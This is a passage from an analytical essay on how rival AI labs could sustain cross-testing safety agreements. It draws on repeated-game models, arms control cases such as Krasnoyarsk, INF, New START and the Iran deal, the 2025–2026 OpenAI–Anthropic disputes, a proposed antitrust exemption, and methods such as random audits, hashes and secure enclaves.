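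In the two-lab example, too, the labs need more patience to cooperate when the reward for cheating is larger. OpenAI and Anthropic's good conduct in 2025 is evidence about cooperation when that reward is small, since they gave each other access only to models that were already on sale.

The cases support parts of each argument. Ambiguity mattered in borderline cases under the ABM Treaty and in the INF Treaty's exemption for fixed launchers. Incapacity explains some other breaches. Albania missed its deadline for destroying its chemical weapons, reportedly because its incinerator burned out. Help was a sensible response, since punishment would have achieved nothing. But confusion can't explain a secret biological weapons program or repeated gas attacks, and technical advice wouldn't have prevented them.

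The Krasnoyarsk case supports both views. The United States kept talking and stayed in the treaty, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend, and it signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the radar was still standing. But in 1988 it declared that it would make no more nuclear arms agreements until the radar came down. Shevardnadze cited a future arms agreement as a reason for giving way, which suggests the pressure mattered. Mikhail Gorbachev's government also wanted better relations than its predecessors had, so the same pressure might have failed a few years earlier.

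The INF dispute fits neither theory well. Two sessions of the commission failed to settle it, as did sanctions and an ultimatum. Downs and colleagues are probably right that a treaty banning a whole class of missiles needed strong enforcement, but the strongest penalty available was to end the treaty, which deters only a country that wants to keep it. Russia may not have wanted to, since it had complained for years that the treaty restricted it while its neighbors built intermediate-range missiles. Similarly, the threat to stop testing would hardly deter a lab that could do almost as well alone.

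We can't tell from these cases how common deliberate cheating is. They are well known because they were serious and hard to settle, while disputes that a commission resolved quietly get less attention. Downs and colleagues better explain the worst violations, but most disagreements under a testing agreement might still be the kind Chayes and Chayes describe.

Downs and colleagues also describe a case where a better rule made enforcement easier. For more than 20 years, an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged 3 to 30 times the legal limit. From 1978, governments required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive.

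### What carries over to AI labs

Rules about visible actions should work better for AI labs than rules about purpose or effort, as they did for tankers. "Run at least 5,000 test conversations on each model and hand over the logs" is easier to check than "test thoroughly". But a lab could follow that rule by running 5,000 useless conversations. The United States had a similar problem at Krasnoyarsk, where everyone could see where the Soviet radar was, but the Soviets could still dispute what it was for.

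Labs would also have to deal with secret evidence. Suppose A's security team finds a pattern of queries that suggests B is using its test access for distillation. If A explains how it spotted the pattern, B learns how to avoid detection. But if A keeps its methods secret, B can deny the charge, and other companies have no reason to believe A. The INF dispute suggests that rivals should agree, before anyone makes an accusation, on who may examine such evidence and how it will be protected. It also suggests that a lab should not rely on threats to end an agreement that its partner may be glad to leave.

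Much of arms control depended on weapons being large, slow to build and countable. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers and bombers, with data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year, according to SIPRI. A missile probably changes little in the months after an inspection, but a lab can copy an AI model in hours and change its behavior with new instructions or a short round of training. Inspectors would therefore learn little from counting models, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the next. They could count data centers more easily, but they still wouldn't know which version of a model was running inside.

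Violations are also harder to undo in AI. The Soviets lost the radar's military benefit when they dismantled it. A lab that has trained on a rival's outputs could delete the data and the resulting model, but its staff would remember what they had learned, and outsiders couldn't be sure that no copies remained.

Disputes over AI would also need to be settled quickly. The Krasnoyarsk dispute took more than six years, long enough for 25 rounds of quarterly testing, and all the models in the 2025 exercise were replaced in far less time than that. A commission that meets only when diplomats can agree on a date would usually rule on a model that was no longer in use.

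Labs have two advantages over states. They can buy access to each other's released models as ordinary customers and compare them with the versions supplied for testing, whereas the United States could not buy a Russian 9M729 missile and measure its fuel tanks. They can also write contracts that a court will enforce, while states can usually go before an international court only if both sides consent. Neither advantage helps much with unreleased models, because customers can't buy access to them and their theft may be impossible to prove in court.

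## How disputes over other matters spread to a safety agreement

Rival labs deal with each other on many matters besides safety tests, and a dispute over one can spread to another. Issue linkage means making conduct on one matter depend on conduct on another, as when a lab stops sharing safety findings because of a quarrel over advertising. Linkage can sustain an agreement that would fail on its own, but it can also end one that nobody has violated.

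### How linking two issues can help

Economists first studied linkage among companies that compete in several markets at once. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked when such contact helps firms keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its rival in one market may face retaliation in all of them, but if it expects that, it may as well undercut its rival everywhere. If the firms and markets are identical, the gain from cheating grows as fast as the punishment, so meeting in more markets makes no difference. Linkage helps when firms have more than enough reason to cooperate in one market and too little in another.

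Suppose labs A and B have two agreements and a discount factor of δ = 0.4. Issue X is cross-testing, where a lab that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Issue Y is a promise to warn each other about attacks on their models. A lab that breaks this promise gains 1 once, by saving its staff some work, and loses 3 in every later round because the other lab stops sending warnings. At δ = 0.4, losing 1 in every later round is equivalent to losing δ / (1 − δ), or about 0.67, today.

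| | Gain from cheating now | Present value of later losses | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X alone** | 2 | 1.33 | No |
| **Y alone** | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| **X and Y linked** | 3 | 3.33 | Yes |

If a violation of either agreement ends both, a lab that decides to cheat will cheat on both. Cheating would gain the lab 3 and lose it 3.33, so it complies. Cross-testing alone would need a δ of at least 0.5, the warnings alone 0.25, and the linked pair 0.375.

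The margin is small, however. If B builds a model that is especially worth copying, and A's gain from cheating on the tests rises from 2 to 2.5, A's total gain from cheating becomes 3.5, which is enough to make A cheat on both agreements. The labs then also lose the warnings, which would have survived under a separate agreement.

Airlines behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that the more routes two US airlines shared, the closer their fares were and the less those fares changed. But airlines can look up each other's fares, while labs see much less of what their rivals do. Labs can also lawfully link fewer issues. Their largest common interests are commercial, and a promise to compete less hard in return for honest testing would probably violate antitrust law. Issue Y would therefore have to be another safety matter.

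### How one false alarm can end four agreements

The example assumes that both labs see every violation and never imagine one. Suppose instead that they have four agreements, each with a false alarm rate of α = 0.1 per round, and that the errors are independent. If an alarm on any one issue ends all four, the chance of a false break-off in each round is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁴ = 0.34.

Linking the agreements reduces the expected time to the first false alarm from 10 rounds to 2.9. With quarterly rounds, a single agreement between honest labs has a 66% chance of lasting a year, compared with 19% for the linked group.

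Linkage does the most damage to an agreement that would rarely have false alarms by itself. A safety agreement with an α of 0.02 would run for 50 quarters on average before a false alarm. If the labs tie it to three commercial matters with an α of 0.1 each, the average falls to 3.5 quarters.

The possibility of a dispute can also do harm, because δ includes the chance of another round. Suppose the labs' δ would otherwise be 0.6, but each quarter brings a 20% chance that a lawsuit or a fight over customers will end the tests. That risk lowers δ to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5 in the running example. Each lab now does better to cheat at once, even though no dispute has occurred.

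### Why the response rule matters

Linkage can reduce false alarms if the labs judge all the issues together. *Multimarket Contact, Imperfect Monitoring, and Implicit Collusion* (Matsushima, 1998) proved that firms with imperfect evidence can't achieve the full value of cooperation in a single market, but can come close to it if they meet in enough markets, with almost no more patience than firms with perfect evidence need. With 100 issues and a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1, honest labs should expect about 10 bad signals per round. At a detection rate of β = 0.5, a lab that cheated on everything would produce about 50, so the labs could ignore a dozen alarms and still catch it.

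Four issues are enough to show the effect. Each has the payoffs of the running example, with α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, and every break-off is permanent.

| Response rule | Chance of a false break-off per quarter | Average wait for one | Average payoff per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat each issue separately** | 10% for each issue | 10 quarters | 2.05 |
| **End all four after one alarm** | 34% | 2.9 quarters | 1.49 |
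| **End all four after two alarms in the same quarter** | 5% | 19 quarters | 2.36 |
| **End all four after three alarms in the same quarter** | 0.4% | 270 quarters | Fails to deter cheating on a single issue |

Linking the same four agreements works better than keeping them separate under the two-alarm rule, but much worse under the one-alarm rule. Under the two-alarm rule, cheating on one issue raises the chance of a break-off only from 5% to 15%, but the cheating lab risks losing all four agreements. If three alarms are required, cheating on one issue adds only about one percentage point to the chance of a break-off, which is too little to deter it.

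*Optimal collusion under imperfect monitoring in multimarket contact* (Kobayashi and Ohta, 2012) gives a limit on what any such rule can achieve. In its model, firms using the best symmetric arrangement lose no more across all markets together than they would in the most tempting market alone. Here, the labs would lose 0.5 per quarter to false alarms in total, instead of 0.5 on each issue, and the limit on the average payoff would rise from 2.5 to about 2.88. But to reach that limit, the labs would have to break off cooperation only when all four signals were bad at once. That threat is so remote that it would deter cheating only if δ were above 0.998.

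The gain from linking issues also depends on the kind of evidence each issue produces. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, the economist Charles Thomas found that firms may gain nothing by linking a market they observe perfectly to one they don't. In his model, linking a market can help another only if the first market's signals are fairly noisy. Labs might therefore gain little by tying a rule they can check exactly, such as a cap on the number of queries, to one they can hardly check, such as a duty to report every finding.

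All of this assumes that errors are independent and that the labs see the same evidence. If a leaked memo makes A's managers suspicious of everything B does, alarms may go off on all four issues in the same quarter, and waiting for a second alarm offers no protection. Theory offers less guidance when each lab sees only its own evidence. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* presents the first substantial class of strategies in which linkage makes a difference in that case.

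### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START worked well for years before disputes over other matters disrupted it. By February 2023, the United States and Russia had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The two countries had agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, about six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia responded by exempting all its sites.

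Russia said it halted inspections because American visa and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching the United States. The Biden administration replied that the inspectors had visas and could take commercial flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* described the halt as a protest against American support for Ukraine. A dispute about flights should have been easy to settle in the commission the treaty provided for that purpose, but Russia called off its November meeting days before it was due to start, blaming the state of relations with the United States, and refused to set a new date.

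President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, reports that Putin would resume it only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, tried to keep the issues separate by offering to discuss strategic weapons "irrespective of anything else going on in the world", but one party can link issues without the other's consent.

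The wider conflict ended inspections under New START long before it ended the treaty's limits. Russia promised to stay within those limits and to keep announcing missile launches. The United States later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024 but had not done so on a large scale, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The limits probably suited Russia anyway, whereas the inspections were useful to the United States. Two labs in a commercial dispute might behave similarly, each stopping the other from testing its models while promising to keep them safe.

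New START expired on February 5, 2026. The war did not directly cause the expiry, because the treaty allowed only one extension and the two countries had used it in 2021. But they had negotiated no replacement. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the limits for another year without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) that Russia never received a formal answer. By the time the treaty expired, the objection had moved from Ukraine to countries that had never signed it. The day after the expiry, an American official told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when the United States faced several,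 RFE/RL reported.

### The US exit from the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to restrict its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and could stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to these limits. In 2016 they noted two small breaches of another limit, on heavy water, and Iran corrected both.

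Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway. He objected to the deal's terms, such as the expiry dates on its main limits, and to what it left out, including Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups across the Middle East. Two weeks later, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands for a new agreement, including that Iran withdraw its forces from Syria and release American prisoners.

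The United States attempted the kind of linkage in the X and Y example. It hoped that the threat of renewed sanctions, which had been strong enough to secure the nuclear limits, would also win concessions on missiles and militias. But Iran's leaders considered their missiles and militias essential to their security, so including them added far more temptation to defect than the sanctions could outweigh. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about a year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

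Supporters of the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal argued that the deal had never been separate from disputes over Iran's missiles and allies, because sanctions relief gave Iran money for both. This is a serious objection to narrow agreements, because an agreement's benefits may affect subjects that negotiators left out of the text. A lab might similarly object that cross-testing improves its rival's products.

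The United States left the deal over matters the inspectors weren't there to measure, so more accurate inspections would not have saved it. It also left after a change of president. A lab that estimates δ should allow for the chance that its partner will get a new chief executive who dislikes the arrangement.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's API access

OpenAI and Anthropic had a commercial dispute while they were preparing to publish the results of their 2025 tests. In early August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, a report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing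 product or train a competing model. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* noted that Anthropic left some questions about this exception unanswered. The dispute did not stop the two companies from publishing their joint results a few weeks later. However, they had already finished the tests, and publishing the results required less trust than starting a new round would have.

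The exception may be hard to apply because the same queries can serve several purposes. According to WIRED's sources, OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models at coding and creative writing. It also checked how Claude responded to prompts about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI used the results to adjust its own models. A safety researcher and a lawyer at Anthropic could sincerely disagree about whether some of this was testing or help in building a competing product. That makes it a likely source of perception errors, and a reason to separate safety access from ordinary access by contract.

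OpenAI could have retaliated by cutting off Anthropic's access, but its statement indicates that it had not. Anthropic had also limited its response to the access in dispute. If either company had ended all cooperation, a disagreement over a coding tool could have stopped the safety results from appearing.

### The companies' disputes in 2026

The rivalry became more public in February 2026, when Anthropic ran advertisements around the Super Bowl that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "clearly dishonest". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, saw this as the beginning of a "trash talk era" in AI.

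A more serious dispute followed within weeks. OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, while Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for failing to reach a similar deal. In a leaked memo to employees, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater". In *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, Goldman asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could expect from leaders who got along so badly.

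The companies also disagree about how to count revenue. ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a republished Reuters report, describes an April memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer told staff that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic counts everything customers pay, including the share it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after Microsoft's share. Anthropic said its method followed established accounting practice. The dispute mattered more than usual because both companies were preparing to go public, and they filed confidentially within about a week of each other in June. Executives on each side pressed their banks for information about the other's plans, and some banks that worked for both set up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

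No public report shows that any of these disputes interrupted joint safety work. The two companies negotiated a testing contract that year despite their hostility, though it may have contributed to their failure to complete one. OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind also went ahead, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind immediately commented, so only OpenAI had described the talks.

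The companies may have deliberately kept their quarrels away from safety, or they may have had too little joint work under way to be worth interrupting. Public reports don't show which explanation is right, and a company that quietly delayed a rival's tests because of a week of bad press would have no reason to announce it.

Goldman's clearest example of harm to safety comes from competition, which would continue even if the two chief executives became friends. Anthropic had recently dropped a commitment from its safety policy to unilaterally hold back a new model when it didn't yet know how to make the model safe.

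Safety tests could also make other disputes worse. Elon Musk argued for cross-testing partly by saying that if a lab released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Musk meant that the lab would have to take the warning seriously. But as Ehsan points out, the warning would also leave a written record for anyone who later sued the lab, and a lab that stayed out of the tests would have no such record. The same document could worry investors just as the lab was trying to sell them shares. A lab might therefore refuse to be tested because it fears lawsuits from its customers, even if it trusts the rival that would run the tests.

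## Limiting what is shared and tested

Rival labs have less to fear from cross-testing if they agree to share less, because a partner that cheats can steal less and the labs have less to argue about. But sharing less also gives each lab less evidence that the other is complying, a problem governments have struggled with for a century.

### When inspection endangers the inspected

Countries rarely agree to limit their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors can learn more than whether a country is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each country fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a country could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

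Two labs can stand in for the countries in their model. In any round, lab B can try to cheat, with probability q of success, and A will always notice if it succeeds. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability β. Either way, the agreement then ends. Let D be the value that the agreement creates for the two labs together, which is the most that A could offer B as a reward for complying. Let G be what B gains from successful cheating, compared with its payoff if A punishes it. If trying costs nothing, B complies when

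[q + β(1 − q)]D ≥ qG, or β ≥ q(G/D − 1) / (1 − q).

If q is 20%, A must detect at least half of the failed attempts when G is three times D, and at least three-quarters when G is four times D. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Opening B to more inspection raises β, but it also teaches A more about B. Beyond some level of inspection, A would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. That level is the maximum, called the security requirement, and a deal is possible only if the minimum needed to deter violations lies below it. If inspection revealed only whether B was complying, some level of it would always be enough, however tempting the violation.

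Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against the regime.

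Negotiators of the INF Treaty avoided the same problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspections largely by what officials believed at the time, and officials may exaggerate that danger. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their military had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. In the 1930s, Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. A lab might likewise refuse access because it does less safety work than the public believes, and its partner couldn't easily tell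 whether the lab was avoiding embarrassment or hiding a violation.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What it can detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Public API** | Faults in the product that customers use | Little that a customer couldn't already get |
| **API with safeguards relaxed** | Dangerous abilities that filters normally hide | Harmful outputs, and how far the lab relies on its filters |
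| **Unreleased models** | Faults that the lab can still fix before release | New abilities and launch plans |
| **Internal records or weights** | Training on the rival's tests, concealed findings and undeclared models | Research methods, or the whole model |

A lab can learn a good deal about a rival's released models by testing them through a public API, but it learns nothing this way about models the rival uses only internally. Governments could similarly monitor battleships without inspectors under the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards.

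Testing a model with its safeguards relaxed, as both companies did in 2025, shows whether the model itself refuses a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks it. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model could run it without the filter. But a list of requests that only the filter stops would also help an attacker.

B can check whether A supplied a doctored version of an unreleased model by repeating some of its tests after the release. This would expose a crude substitution, but a few weeks late. Different results would not prove that A had doctored the model, since A might have changed it for good reasons before release, perhaps to fix a fault that B had reported.

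Sharing internal records would settle more disputes than any other kind of access, but it would also expose trade secrets. A training log that shows whether lab A used lab B's tests also shows how A trains its models. Handing over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let B search for hidden behavior but would also give it the whole product. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. No lab is likely to give a competitor that much access.

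The first two levels are therefore realistic for rivals who distrust each other. Whether the third is realistic depends on how much a competitor could gain from a few weeks' warning, and the fourth probably requires inspection by someone other than the rival.

### Distillation, trade secrets and liability

A cap on queries can make distillation harder without ruining safety tests. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, cites public reports that Chinese actors used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American models. A safety tester needs only a few thousand conversations to catch a fairly rare fault, so a cap of 10,000 would leave room for thorough tests. A few thousand well-chosen answers could still help a rival copy a particular skill, so the labs should also limit the subjects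 testers can ask about. For example, a tester checking whether a model will help with biological weapons doesn't need its solutions to hard programming problems.

Trade secrets need separate protection. American law protects a secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, so a lab that showed a rival its methods without a confidentiality agreement could lose its legal claim to them. The labs can name the staff who may see test results and keep those people off competing products for a time. Outside testers raise the same concern, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes it as an objection to a bill that would require labs to be audited by government-licensed organizations.

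Liability is harder to limit, because a court can order a company to hand over a confidential report. The labs can at least decide in advance which findings are serious enough to require a written warning and how quickly the developer must answer. The record would then show both that the developer knew of the danger and what it did about it. Ehsan argues that a rule for every lab would remove the legal advantage of staying out of the tests, but warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

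### The proposed antitrust exemption

Competition law may deter labs even from cooperation that a court would allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other labs. Federal agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

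The article recommends an antitrust exemption that its writers helped develop, and the obstacle may be smaller than they suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate implies.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

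The bill lists six risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It names testing as a permitted purpose, so cross-testing for those risks should qualify. Parts of the 2025 exercise probably would not, because they tested for made-up facts and sycophancy, which are not on the list.

A company that receives information could use it only for security and would have to set up internal controls against other uses. If B used A's test results to improve a product, B could lose its exemption. But the bill gives A no new right to compensation, so the labs would still need their own contract.

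AIP's legislative tracker entry for the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that the labs don't need to wait for Congress, because a state government could authorize them to coordinate on safety.

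Critics suspect that the largest labs want an exemption to restrain competition. Mills reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued that the labs' calls for safety looked like a disguised anticompetitive scheme. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety.

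Supporters reply that the bill would be hard to abuse. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the risks. They add that guidance alone would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

That reply is more convincing for testing than for agreed delays. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says that price-fixing and dividing up markets would stay illegal. But the bill's clause against them mentions only exchanges of information, not agreed delays. The bill would also keep notices of planned delays secret, so smaller competitors might never learn of them. Cross-testing doesn't require an agreed delay, because two labs can report each other's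 faults and still decide separately when to release.

### Ways to reveal less

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules, known as managed access, for protecting secrets during a challenge inspection. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it withholds violates the treaty. Governments have rehearsed managed access in mock inspections. But since no member seems to have requested a real challenge inspection, nobody knows how well managed access would work against a country hiding a violation.

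Labs could use the same random selection. Suppose A lists 50 training runs, and B picks 10 at random to check for signs that A trained on its tests. If A cheated in one run, B has a 20% chance of picking it, and if A cheated in five, B has a 69% chance of picking at least one. Even 20% could be enough, because a detection rate of about 11% would deter cheating in the two-lab example at δ = 0.9 if the checks never raised false alarms. B would see only a fifth of the listed runs, but it could not check any run that A had left off the list.

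Labs could also agree on the tests in advance, which would stop a tester from using safety as an excuse to explore a rival's product. But the developer could then prepare for those tests. To prevent this, the labs could agree only on the subjects, and B could give A a hash of its exact questions, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file, before testing begins. When B reveals the questions afterward, A can use the hash to check that B did not change them. The cryptography is well established and takes little compute, though B needs new questions for every round.

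Commercial contracts routinely require data to be deleted, but deletion is hard to verify, so it is safer to let B's testers work on A's computers and take away only an agreed report. But A can then see B's tests, so B has to trust A not to train on them.

A separate contract for safety testing would protect access from commercial disputes, addressing the problem that arose when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary API access. The testing would have its own accounts and staff, and the labs would promise not to suspend it over any other dispute. Lawyers know how to write such clauses, but none has yet been tested in a public contract between rival AI labs. A lab determined to tie safety access to a commercial dispute could still break the promise and pay damages.

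Secure computation would reveal even less. The most practical version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. A would load its model, B would load its tests, and the enclave would release only the agreed result, much as the INF sensor was meant to do with missiles. Companies already sell such chips, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken several designs, so the labs would have to agree on where to keep the machine. Standards are also unsettled, and Mills reports that an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, has urged the US government to define levels of assurance for AI.

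Purely cryptographic methods don't rely on a trusted chip. B could use a zero-knowledge proof, for example, to check that a result came from a particular model without seeing the weights. These methods add so much computation that they are still impractical for thorough tests of the largest models.

Perfect secrecy would make grading errors harder to find. In 2025, OpenAI had to read Claude's failed answers to discover that its automatic grader had scored Claude unfairly. An enclave that released only a score would have hidden the mistake from both companies.

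### Raising the stakes slowly

Labs can change the level of access over time. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson studied partners who are unsure of each other's intentions and raise the stakes over time as long as neither cheats. He found that two willing partners can reach full cooperation however pessimistic they are at first, provided they start small enough.

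Suppose that access to unreleased models is worth 2 per quarter to each lab if both comply, compared with no agreement. A hostile lab could cheat once, gaining 30 and costing its partner 30. Lab A has a δ of 0.9 and sees a 60% chance that B is hostile. If they begin with full access and a hostile B cheats at once, A can expect

0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10,

so it refuses. If they begin at a tenth of those stakes, a B that cheats at once costs A only 3.

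The danger is that B will behave well until the stakes are higher. If the stakes are multiplied by r each quarter, waiting one quarter doesn't pay for B as long as

30 ≥ 2 + δ × r × 30, or r ≤ 28 / (30δ),

where δ is B's discount factor. For an impatient B with a δ of 0.5, the stakes can rise by up to 87% a quarter and reach the full level in a year. A's expected payoff is then about 4.3, so the agreement is worth starting. For a patient B with a δ of 0.9, the stakes can rise by only 3.7% a quarter, and full access would take 16 years. Watson allows either partner to be hostile, which gives a cheat another reason to act early, since its partner might otherwise cheat first. But starting small works much better against a lab that wants a quick gain than against one that can wait.

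A and B might start with released models, then relax the safeguards, then give each other one day with a new model before its release, and later a week. Lengthening the early access would let them raise the stakes gradually. They would also have to watch for unplanned increases. A week of early access is worth more when the model is more capable, so keeping the same terms for two years could increase the temptation to defect faster than the labs intended.

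### A joint warning about cryptography

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5, 2026, published by Anthropic (2026), is an example of narrow cooperation. The companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also committed to moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses do not affect.

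The companies' statement told the public what it needed to do without revealing how to attack anything, and it did not require either company to open its models to the other. It came at the end of a year of public hostility between them, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on a narrow subject even when their relationship is bad.

However, neither company had much temptation to cheat, because both depend on secure communications and neither had an obvious way to profit by publishing an attack. Neither said it had checked the other's findings. The statement is therefore good evidence that rivals can coordinate a warning, but weak evidence that one would tell the other about a fault in its own unreleased model.

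### What a narrow scope leaves out

A lab planning something dangerous could keep it outside the agreement. It might pass every test of its released models while secretly using a more capable model to speed up its research. The interwar naval treaties had a similar weakness. They limited large warships for more than a decade, but competition in air and ground forces continued. The Iran nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon.

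Coe and Vaynman answer that demanding complete access often prevents any agreement. Such access to Iran could have shown the United States which targets to bomb. Britain helped sink the broader interwar proposals by refusing inspections, but the narrower limits on battleships still saved money. For AI labs, the case for a narrow scope is strongest when the danger is a fault that the developer doesn't know about and would want to fix. It is much weaker when the danger is the developer's intentions, because a lab that wants to hide something also helps decide what the tests cover.

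A narrow agreement could do harm if regulators took a clean test result for one model as approval of the whole lab. The labs can reduce this risk by publishing what they did not test. They could also declare how many unreleased models above an agreed level of ability they use internally, without giving each other access to them. A lab could lie, but if a former employee later revealed an undeclared model, the other lab would have evidence of a clear breach.

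## Putting an independent body between the rivals

Even a narrow testing agreement leaves each lab with evidence the other can't see and a commercial reason to doubt what the other reports. A neutral intermediary, independent of both labs, could take over the work that makes them suspicious. The labs would then have to trust the intermediary instead of each other, and other fields have learned a good deal about when people trust such bodies.

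### Four jobs for an intermediary

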